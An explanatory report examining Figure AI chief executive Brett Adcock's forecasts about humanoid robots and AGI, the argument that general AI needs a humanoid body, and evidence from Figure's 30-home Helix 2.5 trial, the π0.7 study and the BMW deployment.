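# Brett Adcock on humanoid robots and artificial general intelligence: his claims, his dates and the evidence

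## What Adcock has said about humanoids, AGI and dates

Brett Adcock is an American entrepreneur who founded Figure AI, usually called Figure, in 2022 and is its chief executive. The company is based in San Jose, California, and makes humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and size and usually have two arms, two hands and two legs. It has built three generations, Figure 01, 02 and 03, and has designed a fourth.

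According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Adcock studied business at the University of Florida and in 2013 co-founded Vettery, an online recruitment marketplace, which the Adecco Group bought in 2018. That year he also co-founded Archer Aviation, a maker of electric air taxis that listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021. Since starting Figure, he has set up Cover, a security company that aims to prevent school shootings, and Hark, an AI company with an office near Figure's. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025. Adcock raises money on his forecasts, and he has made several of them in conversation with people whose firms or funds own part of Figure.

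Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks a person can. People disagree about whether physical tasks count. This matters here because software that could do any desk job but could not empty a dishwasher would be AGI under only one of the two definitions. A general-purpose robot is one meant to do many different jobs without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. Figure is trying to build one that runs on Helix, its own family of vision-language-action models. These are neural networks (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that turn camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. Figure showed the first Helix in February 2025 and followed it with Helix 02 and Helix 2.5 in 2026.

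### 2022 and 2023: warehouses first

Figure launched publicly in March 2023 with a Master Plan that Adcock dates to 2022. *Figure Humanoid Robot Startup Comes Out of Stealth* (Huff, 2023) lists the plan's three steps: build a "feature-complete electromechanical humanoid", get it to handle objects as a person would, and bring humanoids into the labour force. Adcock wrote that the effort would take billions of dollars, and on launch day he tweeted the slogan "One robot for every human on the planet." None of the three steps has a date, and AGI is not one of them.

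Figure 01 was still a drawing when Ackerman (2023), in *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*, noted that it "does not yet exist" and took the company seriously mainly because of its engineers. Jerry Pratt, the chief technology officer, said the robot would use no secret technology, just "a new design, with really solid engineering".

Adcock later remembered a broader problem. In a March 2025 talk, available as a machine transcript in Coconote's *Humanoid Robots Revolutionizing Industries*, he said the 2022 pitch depended on three things nobody had done. The first was hardware that works at human speed and never fails. The second was control by a neural network, because "you can't write code your way out of this". The third was generalisation, meaning that a robot could look at something it had never seen, hear an instruction and carry it out. He recalled telling recruits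 that the odds were "pretty low".

The first dates came in May 2023, in New Atlas' *High-tech renaissance man Brett Adcock on Figure's humanoid robots*. Figure aimed to have humanoids doing commercial work by 2024, with limited production as early as 2025. Adcock himself was less definite. He wanted the robot working in the lab within 12 months, hoped for a first, very small pilot within 24, and said useful paid work "could be next year, could be the year after". Warehouses would come first because the work there varies little and happens indoors, away from customers. The home would follow "at some chapter in the book", after the commercial workforce.

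In that interview, much of what he described as missing was machinery and basic software. He said Figure could not buy good actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints) or good control software off the shelf, so it had to make them. He thought a warehouse robot could probably manage without much understanding of the world, but a home robot would need that understanding, which he expected to come from language models combined with vision. But he also said that "in the limit this is basically an AI business", and that Figure would need data from robots at work to train the rest of the fleet. He saw teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, as a way to get started but a poor way to run a business.

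In a second interview that year, New Atlas' *Getting philosophical with future robot overlord Brett Adcock*, Adcock looked further ahead. He said humanoids would do basic work for companies within two or three years, and that in about 20 years "everybody's gonna want a personal humanoid" to fold laundry and run errands. He defended the human shape by saying that people built the world for human bodies, so a humanoid fits into it as it is. In the near term he saw a shortage of workers and no mass job losses. In the long run, he said, physical work would become "probably optional" and some form of universal basic income "almost a requirement".

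In that conversation, Adcock first spoke of AGI as one of several hopeful developments, along with longer lives and space travel. He became less sure when the interviewer pressed him on where these might lead. "It feels like we're rushing into AGI," he said, and "it's our duty" to make the outcome a positive one. Asked how to avoid the worst cases, he began with "I don't know", then suggested having good intentions and recognizing that a good future is "not always guaranteed", but he named no particular safeguard.

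Adcock said that armed forces had contacted Figure and that the company did not take their calls. He said "we'll do no military work ever", but added that humanoids would probably suit warfare rather well. The pledge binds only Figure, and Adcock did not dispute his interviewer's point that once humanoids are a solved problem, other people can use them for whatever they like.

An undated culture statement that Figure publishes under Adcock's name has the same order of events as these interviews. In it, robots go first into jobs that are unsafe or short of workers, and "longer term" into homes and elderly care, while building the company at a global scale "will take decades".

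### 2024 and 2025: OpenAI, Helix and the "deployment vector"

At the end of February 2024, Figure announced $675 million in new funding and a partnership with OpenAI. O'Brien (2024) reported in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* that OpenAI would build specialised models for Figure's robots so they could "process and reason from language". Adcock had told O'Brien's news agency a year earlier that if humanoids could do the work people avoid, Figure could sell "millions of humanoids, billions maybe".

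In an August 2024 interview with Peter Diamandis, an investor and podcast host whose fund owns a stake in Figure, Adcock spoke of a larger number, 10 billion humanoids by 2040, with 3 to 5 billion in the workforce and the rest belonging to individuals. The source for this is a summary, *The Man Taking on Tesla in the Race for Humanoid Robots*, which describes the number in one place as what "could be deployed" and in another as the size of a market, so it is hard to tell whether he was forecasting or describing a possibility. Ten billion robots in 16 years means an average of more than 600 million a year. According to the same summary, Figure was making about one a week at the time.

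In that interview Adcock also gave the earliest version of his argument linking robots to AGI, that if AGI exists only in digital form, people end up as the labour force that carries out its decisions. That year he also told TIME that Figure 02 could perform 80% to 90% of manual human tasks and that everyone would eventually own a humanoid.

The partnership with OpenAI lasted about a year. In Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure* (spring 2026), Adcock gave two reasons for ending it. He said his own engineers "were running circles around OpenAI" in designing and testing models for robots. He also believed that OpenAI was becoming interested in robotics itself while watching Figure's work. Ending the deal left Figure in sole control of Helix. This is one side's account, given well after the event and with some relish ("And so I fired him"). It is also odd that Adcock described OpenAI's interest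 in robotics as new, because it was public from the start. O'Brien's report on the original deal mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken of investing in robot hardware.

Helix led Adcock to bring forward his dates for home robots. Early in 2025 The Decoder's *Figure AI accelerates timeline for household robot launch* reported that Figure would begin testing household robots that year, two years sooner than planned, and that Adcock credited the new model. In March, on stage with Diamandis at Diamandis's Abundance summit, Adcock said that getting robots to work at BMW, Figure's first customer, had taken a year, while the second customer's task had taken under 30 days with Helix. He said this had "pushed our timeline left multiple years for the home". The tests he had in mind were modest and would take place in his own house or those of his engineers. He gave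 a wider window, "this decade", for robots that do long hours of housework on spoken request.

Adcock's best-known line comes from the same talk. *Moonshots EP 156* (2025), a summary of the published episode, lists it first in his case, and the transcript gives the context. Asked why he started Figure, Adcock said that "we really need to figure out a way to give like AGI a body". He argued that an AGI living on a server would have to ask people, or boss them around, to get anything done in the physical world, a future he called almost dystopian. The humanoid was therefore "the ultimate deployment vector for AGI", a single machine able to do everything a person can without a change of hardware. In this form, his claim is that the robot would let AGI act in the physical world, wherever the AGI comes from.

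He also said that a lack of data was holding the home robot back. Figure had trained Helix on roughly 500 hours of data, and he felt "data bound" and wanted about a hundred times as much.

In autumn 2025, Adcock's claims became larger and his dates vaguer. "We're building a new species," he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, in October at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference, according to OODA Loop's *We're building a new species, not robots*. Salesforce had just invested in Figure. A month later, Kanchwala (2025), in *We will see billions of humanoids on the planet in our lifetime*, reported his view that humanoids would end up doing most things in the physical world. "In our lifetime" is a much looser deadline than 2040, when Adcock, born in 1986, will turn 54.

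### 2026: unseen homes and "baby AGI"

Adcock predicted on LinkedIn that in 2026 humanoids would do unsupervised work lasting several days in homes they had never encountered, with neural networks in control throughout. OODA Loop's *Science fiction could become reality in 2026* paraphrases the prediction but doesn't quote it or date the post. The most demanding condition is that the homes be new to the robot, because the company will have collected no training data in them.

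In a February interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), Adcock said that Figure was limited by data and no longer by hardware or the design of the neural network. Helix 02 had just unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, and he said the same system could do laundry if Figure had enough examples of it. He planned to spend at least $100 million on data that year. He said teleoperation would not supply enough, so the robots would have to learn from recordings of people. *Moonshots EP 229* (2026), another summary from that month, adds that Helix 02 had replaced the last 109,000 lines of hand-written control code.

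Adcock admitted in the February interview that for more than three years after its founding, Figure had no technical system worth scaling up. He made all his 2023 and 2024 forecasts during that period.

In the spring, at the end of Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, Adcock said AGI might arrive "first in these embodiments", meaning the bodies of humanoid robots. He called interaction with the real world "the last missing piece". A year earlier he had described the robot as the means of putting AGI to use, a separate claim that someone could accept while rejecting the newer one.

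In the sit-down interview with Sourcery from the same season, which has a segment headed "Building the World's First Physical AGI", he said Figure had the recipe and that "this year and next will be important". He came closest to defining the goal when he described a machine with the full range of human abilities, "almost like a feeling of a human in a body suit". He also acknowledged the difficulty, saying the work "has almost killed me" and that his standard for a home robot was seven to ten hours of work a day without failure or human help, "every day forever".

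On 17 September Adcock (2026) posted on X that "the holy grail for robotics is being able to generalize", and that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its robot could do so. He described the robot's work there as zero-shot, meaning that it had no further training for those homes. The same month Figure agreed to buy $3.5 billion of computing from the cloud company Nscale, and Adcock added compute to the shortage of data he had already described, saying "we are largely constrained by data and compute".

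In early November he told his staff, and then the public on X, that Figure might have produced the first flicker of general intelligence in a robot. He called it "baby AGI" and the most significant moment of his career in robotics, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, a short digest of a longer Forbes article. The model behind the claim had learned from 37.5 million videos that Figure collected from people in 112 countries. The digest gives no test or threshold for distinguishing baby AGI from a better Helix. Adcock had used similarly strong language in March 2025, when he called the first Helix probably the most important AI update for robotics in human history.

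Adcock gave his latest date for robots in the home on 16 November, again on Diamandis's podcast. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", which means by about mid-May 2027, but stressed that he could not promise it. Figure would start selling to households later, once it had shown the robot to be safe and reliable.

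| When he said it | Claim | Deadline | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First useful paid work, very low volume | 2024, or "the year after" | Warehouses | His words, New Atlas |
| 2023 | A personal humanoid that everybody wants | About 20 years | Home and errands | His words, New Atlas |
| August 2024 | 10 billion humanoids | 2040 | Workplaces and homes | Summary, *The Man Taking on Tesla in the Race for Humanoid Robots* |
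| March 2025 | First home tests | 2025 | Staff homes | His words, Coconote |
| March 2025 | Long hours of housework on spoken request | "This decade" | Homes | His words, Coconote |
| November 2025 | Billions of humanoids | "In our lifetime" | Worldwide | News report, Kanchwala |
| Undated post | Unsupervised work over several days | 2026 | Unseen homes | Summary, OODA Loop |
| Spring 2026 | AGI in the physical world | 2026 and 2027 "important" | Not specified | His words, Sourcery |
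| November 2026 | Several hours of chores | Six months, no promise | Any home | Quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I. |

### What moved and what stayed

Adcock's timeline for home robots changed the most, from a later stage to next spring. Part of that shift comes from his dating different events. One robot could finish an afternoon's chores on schedule without bringing a humanoid for everybody, which he put 20 years away, any closer. Even his recent claims involve different tasks, since his prediction for 2026 was several days of unsupervised work and his November hope was for several hours.

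Adcock once described AGI as something that might arrive alongside robots. He now presents it as the purpose of building them, and he uses the term promotionally, which he did not do in 2023. The main obstacle he names has also changed, from motors and control software to data and computing power, though less abruptly than his 2026 interviews suggest. He was already asking for data from working robots in 2023, and by March 2025 he said he was "data bound".

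Adcock envisions nearly the same end state as he did in the Master Plan, in which one kind of machine, made in enormous numbers, does most physical work and people do such work only if they want to. He also still draws a comparison with the first iPhone. He recalls that it was part of the pitch to recruits in 2022, when the moment was "going to happen right now", and in 2026 he applied it to Figure 04, a robot he has yet to show.

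## The argument that general AI needs a humanoid body

When Adcock calls the humanoid "the ultimate deployment vector for AGI", he could mean any of three things:

- Once somebody has built AGI, a humanoid will be the best body for it (the deployment claim).
- AI will become general by learning in a body, so robots are how people will reach AGI (the route claim).
- An AI that cannot do physical work is not general, however good it is at everything else (the definition claim).

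His clearest statements support the deployment claim. In August 2024 and again in March 2025, he assumed that an AGI already existed on a server and asked how it would get anything done outside it. His answer doesn't depend on who built the AGI or how, so it would hold even if a rival had trained the system entirely on text.

Adcock also suggested briefly, at the end of Sourcery's factory tour in spring 2026, that "it actually might be the case" that AGI comes first in humanoids. On the same tour he said that solving AGI in the physical world was "all going to start here with the hands for us". His reason was that Figure's robots learn from recordings of people, so they need fingers that can copy what those people did. That explains why a humanoid needs good hands, but not why a system without hands couldn't become general first, and Sourcery's account of the tour contains no argument for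 that.

The evidence that he holds the definition claim is weaker. During the tour he spoke of getting to "true AGI", and Sourcery's sit-down interview reports that he wants Figure to be the first to demonstrate AGI in the physical world rather than in a chat interface. But he could want that and still accept that a system in a chat interface could be AGI. Neither account gives a definition of AGI that would settle the question.

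### Does AGI need hands of its own?

Adcock's case for deploying humanoids rests on a fear that an AGI without a body would have to ask people to do its physical work, or order them to. That is not obviously worse than giving it bodies. People can refuse to work for an AGI that depends on them, but an AGI with a few billion humanoids would no longer need their cooperation.

His interviewer at New Atlas raised a related problem in 2023, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that human rights today rest partly on the value of human labour and on people's ability to withhold it. If robots push that value to zero, the interviewer said, whoever owns the robots controls everything. Adcock replied that things were moving so fast that "it feels like we're living in a blur". He gives several good reasons to want robots that do dangerous or tedious work. The picture of an AGI ordering people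 about doesn't add much to them, because people would have some power over an AGI that depended on their labour.

The deployment argument also doesn't show that the body must be humanoid, since an AGI could act through forklifts, drones, laboratory equipment or a pair of arms on a cart. Adcock needs a separate argument for a human shape, and he gave his fullest version of it in that New Atlas interview.

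### The case for the human shape

Adcock first argued that people have built the world to fit the human body. Bins have lips for fingers to grip, tools have handles, and walkways are wide enough for a person. He said a humanoid could therefore go into an Amazon warehouse without changes to the building, which he described as "round peg, round hole". He considered the hand most important because the same hand can lift a bin and chop lettuce.

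Adcock next argued that robots get cheap only when a factory makes a great many of them, and that a company building a different machine for each job never reaches those volumes. A humanoid, he said, is one product that a company could make in the billions. Finally, he argued that if every robot has the same body, everything any of them learns goes towards training one system. In the March 2025 talk, according to Coconote's transcript, he added that a single network could carry over what it learned from one job to another.

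Adcock conceded in 2023 that a humanoid "won't be the best at every single thing". He also agreed that nobody would need a humanoid if people rebuilt the world around different types of robots, and said industry had been heading roughly that way for a hundred years. So his claim is about cost and convenience, and it can be true for some kinds of work but not others.

Much of the world that people built for walking also suits wheels. Warehouses, where Adcock planned to start, have flat floors because carts and pallet jacks roll across them. Legs are more useful in a house with stairs or with toys on the floor, but they bring a risk of falling that a wheeled base largely avoids. Through its "Never Fall" programme, Figure has taught a robot to hobble to a charging station if it loses a knee joint.

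Non-humanoid machines already do some housework. "We had old robots, we called them dishwashers," Adcock said in the March 2025 talk, complaining that people still have to load and unload them. A dishwasher does not look like a person or wash plates the way a person does, but it has taken over most of the job. The remaining work for a humanoid is the loading and unloading.

The argument from volume is stronger, but it doesn't explain how mass sales would begin. Humanoids become cheap if customers buy them in enormous numbers, and customers will do that only if the robots are already cheap and capable enough. Until then, a buyer with one task to automate will compare the humanoid with the best machine for that task. So far, Figure seems to have cut costs more through redesign than through volume. Adcock was already describing Figure 03 as 90% cheaper in March 2025, before it went into production.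 By spring 2026, according to Sourcery's tour, each one cost well under $100,000, compared with hundreds of thousands for Figure 01. The company then planned to build thousands of robots that year and eventually a million a year, so most of the savings from scale, if there are any, would come later.

Manufacturers could also mass-produce a wheeled base with two arms, which has fewer parts than a humanoid. Figure 03 has roughly 40 motors, while a pair of six-jointed arms with simple grippers has about 14, plus the motors that move the base. Motor count is only a rough guide to price, and a humanoid made by the hundred thousand could well cost less than a simpler machine made by the hundred. But the humanoid's extra motors are worth their cost only if they let it do jobs that the simpler machine can't.

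### What π0.7 showed about moving skills between bodies

The data step has weakened most since 2023, because researchers have become better at training one model on many kinds of robot. The best recent evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots of various designs. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They trained it on data from fixed and mobile robots with one or two arms, along with videos of people and material from the web.

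The company's hardest test of transfer was folding laundry. It had collected most of its folding data on small, light, two-armed robots. It then had the model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. It had no folding data from these arms. For comparison, ten of its most experienced teleoperators tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of practice across the company's robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair.

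| | Average task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| Expert teleoperators, first attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The model's movements differed from those in its training data. People operating the small robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 came straight down on the cloth, which suits the larger arms better. In the training data for another task, putting a shirt into a bag, one arm held the bag open while the other put the shirt in, but the model did the job with a single, longer arm.

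This is a problem for the idea that all the data must come from one body, because a company with a mixed fleet can apparently pool much of what its robots learn. But it doesn't refute the idea. Transfer got harder as the robots became less alike, and the company's earlier models did much worse on transfers between the less similar robots. A large share of the training data also came from arms of one general type, so a common body still helped. Every robot in the study used parallel-jaw grippers, which are two flat fingers that open and close. The study didn't test whether skills transfer from a gripper to a five-fingered hand, or from a fixed base to a machine that has to keep its balance.

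The grippers also bear on Adcock's first step. π0.7 used them to make espresso, build boxes, peel vegetables and replace a trash bag, about as well as models that the company had tuned for each job. It also followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. A good deal of housework therefore seems possible without a humanlike hand, though Adcock's 2023 claim that "nothing is better than the hand" may be right for the full range of human tasks.

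Adcock's newer argument for the human shape is that the more a robot's hand resembles a human one, the more directly the robot can use recordings of human work. This seems better than his 2023 argument, because video of people is much more plentiful than recordings from robots. But π0.7 also learned from human video, and it controlled hands with two flat fingers. How much a humanlike hand adds is still unknown, but an experiment could measure it by training the same model on the same videos and running it on both kinds of hand.

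### Could a body be the way to AGI?

Rodney Brooks offers a more serious defence of the route claim than Adcock does. Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI researchers had started with the wrong part of the problem. They gave programs problems already expressed in symbols, such as a chess position or a list of facts about a room. This meant the researchers had done the hard part themselves, which was to look at a messy world and decide what mattered.

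Brooks supported this with the history of life. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only about 450 million more to get from insects to people. Writing is about 5,000 years old. If the time evolution took reflects difficulty, sensing and moving are the hard problems, and language and reasoning are fairly easy for a creature that has solved them. Brooks concluded that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. He also argued that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should constantly check its sensors instead of keeping a detailed internal description of its surroundings.

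He built robots on this plan, each with several simple layers of control that linked sensing directly to action. One layer might keep the robot from hitting obstacles, another make it wander, and a third steer it toward something interesting. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. Another, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs.

None of this requires a human shape. Herbert had wheels and one arm, and the elephant in Brooks's title is intelligent without hands. Later in the 1990s, his group built a humanoid upper body called Cog, partly on the theory that humanlike thought might depend on a humanlike body. That theory is probably the strongest link anyone has made between embodiment and humanoids in particular, but it concerns humanlike thought, which general AI may not need.

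The larger difficulty is that systems with no body have not stalled early, as they should have if reasoning depends on first mastering perception and movement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it. Claude has no body, so machines have reached some of the later stages of Brooks's timetable without going through the middle ones.

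A defender of Brooks can fairly say that language models get their grounding second-hand, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. But if second-hand grounding is enough for research mathematics, a company does not have to build robots to develop AI that can do it.

In robotics, knowledge has been flowing in the opposite direction from the one the route claim predicts. Ai and colleagues started π0.7 from a vision-language model that others had already trained on images and text. They also used a separate image-generating model to draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Those pictures were critical when they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed. The pictures also helped with requests such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, and the robot's knowledge of soup and spoons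 came largely from models that had never handled either.

None of this shows that physical skill will follow from digital skill. An AI can use a proof checker to find exactly which step is wrong, as often as it likes and at almost no cost, while a robot that drops a glass gets one lesson from a slow and expensive trial. Text was also already available in vast quantities, but records of forces and finger movements were not. Allison Okamura, an engineering professor at Stanford, discussed this shortage for the Hoover Institution, which describes it as a "100,000-year data gap" in robot manipulation.

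An experiment with π0.7 supports the same conclusion. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at simple jobs it had not seen before. Removing a random 20% did far less damage. The model still had all its web knowledge, but that could not make up for the missing physical variety.

The narrower claim that AI will learn physical skills from physical data still looks right. But for AGI to come first in humanoids, as Adcock claims, physical experience would have to supply something that mathematics, programming and conversation also require. The past few years have made that harder to believe.

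### Whether physical work is part of the definition

If the definition of AGI includes physical work, however, a system without a body cannot qualify, and "first in these embodiments" becomes almost true by that definition.

Two careful published definitions of AGI leave physical work out. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by how well and how broadly they perform cognitive tasks. It says that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a requirement. It also allows that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, which is a claim about how to reach AGI, separate from how to define it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, memory, vision and hearing. Manual skill is not among them,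 so a robot that could clean any house would get no credit for the physical work.

Other tests do include physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested asking a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when general AI will arrive, and one of its conditions is that the system can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.

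There is a reasonable case for tests like these. Adcock puts human labour at about half of the world's economic output, and much of that labour is manual, so a machine that can't do manual work can't do a large part of what people do. But a physical test doesn't have to require a humanoid. The Metaculus condition requires only suitable actuators, and two arms bolted to a bench might meet it. Someone who fully accepts the definition claim would still need the arguments about cost, volume and data to conclude that the robot should have legs.

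### Hark, the company without a humanoid

Adcock's other AI company, Hark, makes it harder to think he believes the strong version of this argument. He launched it in March 2026, after eight months of secret work, and once described it on his X profile as "personal AGI". In Hark's launch release, he said that "the next computing platform will be personal AI". The company is developing its own models and consumer devices to go with them. It later raised $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Hark Raises $700M Series A at a $6B Valuation*, in which Adcock promises an AI that "actually knows you".

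TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc, a new AI lab building 'personal intelligence'* (2026), which misspells Hark, asks whether a separate company makes more sense than putting the new AI into Figure's robots. In an interview six days later, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026), Adcock answered that the two companies have different objectives. Figure works on humanoids and has to predict the physics of grasping, touch and movement. Hark works on consumer electronics and on models that see, talk and use computers, something like Jarvis, the AI assistant in the Iron Man films.

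Figure and Hark are not completely separate. Figure's robots were using Hark's voice software by March, and the companies arranged to split a data centre from April, each paying for its own half.

Hark's first product was Hark Pro, a software assistant for phones and the web, which came out in October while the company's hardware was still secret. In *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*, Wong (2026) describes seeing a demonstration in which Hark's head of design asked it for a Filet-O-Fish. The AI spent several minutes clicking through a delivery website on a computer in the cloud, then waited for him to confirm the payment. Wong pointed out that he could have ordered faster himself. The demonstration is a small example of an arrangement Adcock has called almost dystopian, in which an AI on a server places the order and people do the cooking and driving.

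Hark suggests that Adcock sees a large market for AI that does no physical work, and that he was willing to use the term AGI for it. That label is hard to reconcile with the view that a humanoid body is the only way to AGI, or part of what the term means. It is compatible with the deployment claim, which allows an intelligence to start out on a phone and get a body later. Hark does not show that Adcock has lost faith in humanoids, since founders often run more than one company, and wanting a specialised team is an ordinary reason to keep them separate.

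## What Figure's robots have done in tests and at work

The most useful evidence on Adcock's dates for home robots is a trial that Figure published in September 2026, because it gives success rates and his interviews don't. In the trial, Figure's robots did chores in 30 homes they had never entered before.

### How Helix works

Helix controls a robot with networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes the first version, in which a slow network, System 2, interprets the camera images and the instruction and passes on a summary of what to do. A fast network, System 1, uses that summary to update the robot's movements 200 times a second, so it can correct a movement while the robot is making it.

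Helix 02 extended this control to the whole body. It added System 0, a small network that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained System 0 in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Figure varied the conditions across about 200,000 simulated environments so that the skill would carry over to real robots.

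Helix 2.5 differs mainly in its pretraining, the broad training a model gets before it adapts to particular tasks. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model already trained on images and text. Figure started Helix 2.5 from random values and pretrained it only on Index, its dataset of human behaviour. Figure's earlier plan for collecting such data, *Project Go-Big*, relied on a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes. Figure also tried buying data, but its *Introducing Index* says vendors could not deliver enough volume, variety or quality. The company then built an app to collect recordings from people directly. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the planned spending at a billion dollars over a year and reports that people earn money for filming themselves doing chores.

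In September, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is as much as about 2,100 people would record if they all filmed at once. At that rate, Index would take a day to gather the hundredfold increase in data that Adcock wanted in March 2025. The two kinds of data aren't equivalent, though, because the earlier data came from robots and Index records people.

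### The 30-home trial

Figure tested its robots on three chores, with 140 attempts at each. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), an article for South Korean users of the PyTorch software, gives the rules and the counts from Figure's own chart.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
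| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the result without Index as 9%, although its own counts come to 8.3%.

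A robot failed if it left even one toy out, or if it folded every towel but dropped one beside the basket. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and pulled the bedding about without following a fixed layout.

The homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already there. Figure used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for each chore.

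But the trial didn't test the robot on any new kind of chore. Figure had trained it on all three in other places and made a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each. Index also contained some examples of the chores, though 华尔街见闻 reports that none of the three made up more than 1.9% of it.

The comparison between the two columns is the strongest part of the trial because both models had the same design, training on each chore and test conditions, and only one had the pretraining. The rise from 35 successes to 237 is far too large to be luck, so pretraining on recordings of people does seem to help a humanoid work in unfamiliar rooms. π0.7 drew heavily on a model trained on images and text, but Helix 2.5 reached 56% without starting from one. The published comparison doesn't include a version of Helix 2.5 that did, so it doesn't show which start is better.

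Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. This supports Adcock's case for buying more data and computing power. It doesn't show how fast the success rate on whole chores will rise, because a small error at the wrong moment can still make the robot drop a towel.

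Figure chose the homes and the chores, ran the trial and scored it, which is a reason for caution. But it gave no partial credit, and a company looking for a flattering number probably would have. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, points out that 56% is too low for dependable housework and that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

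### From one chore to a long job

A robot that can do several hours of housework has to finish many chores in a row. Suppose a job consists of ten chores, and the robot gets one attempt at each, with a 56% chance of success. If the results are independent, its chance of finishing all ten is 0.56^10, or about 0.3%. To have a 90% chance of finishing all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of success at each chore.

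The same effect probably explains why the living room had the worst score. If each toy were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of putting away all of about 14 toys would mean a success rate of roughly 94% per toy, and the robot would still leave at least one toy on the floor most of the time.

Retries would help a great deal. With a second attempt at each failed chore, the robot would finish about 81% of single chores and 12% of ten-chore jobs. With up to six attempts at each chore, it would finish more than 90% of those jobs. These estimates assume that the robot notices every failure and that no failed attempt breaks anything. The 56% already includes some recoveries, because a robot could back away, change its stance or walk round the bed and carry on until its time ran out.

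The assumption of independence is probably a poor one, because a slippery table or a cramped bedroom would cause the same failure repeatedly. In the extreme case, the robot would succeed at everything in 56% of homes and fail at everything in the rest. It would then finish the ten-chore job 56% of the time, and retries would make no difference. The real success rate for the whole job presumably lies between 0.3% and 56%, and results for each home would narrow that range.

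### BMW

Figure's best-documented work for a customer is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The companies announced a commercial agreement in January 2024, and BMW Group tried Figure 02 at the plant for several weeks that year.

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn, "We currently have a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations." But a BMW spokesman told Jason Del Rey of Fortune, for an article published that April, that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time. Until some time in March it had worked only outside production hours, practising picking up parts and putting them in place. It then began doing the same task in live production, still as a single robot.

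BMW would not say whether it had one robot on site or several taking turns, so there may have been a "fleet" if spare machines count. A video Adcock posted at the end of March showed a second robot standing idle beside the first. But robots practising after hours were not performing "end-to-end operations" for a carmaker. Neither Adcock nor Figure answered Fortune's questions.

The work continued through most of 2025. A Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts loaded over an 11-month deployment. BMW Group gives nearly the same totals over ten months and says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

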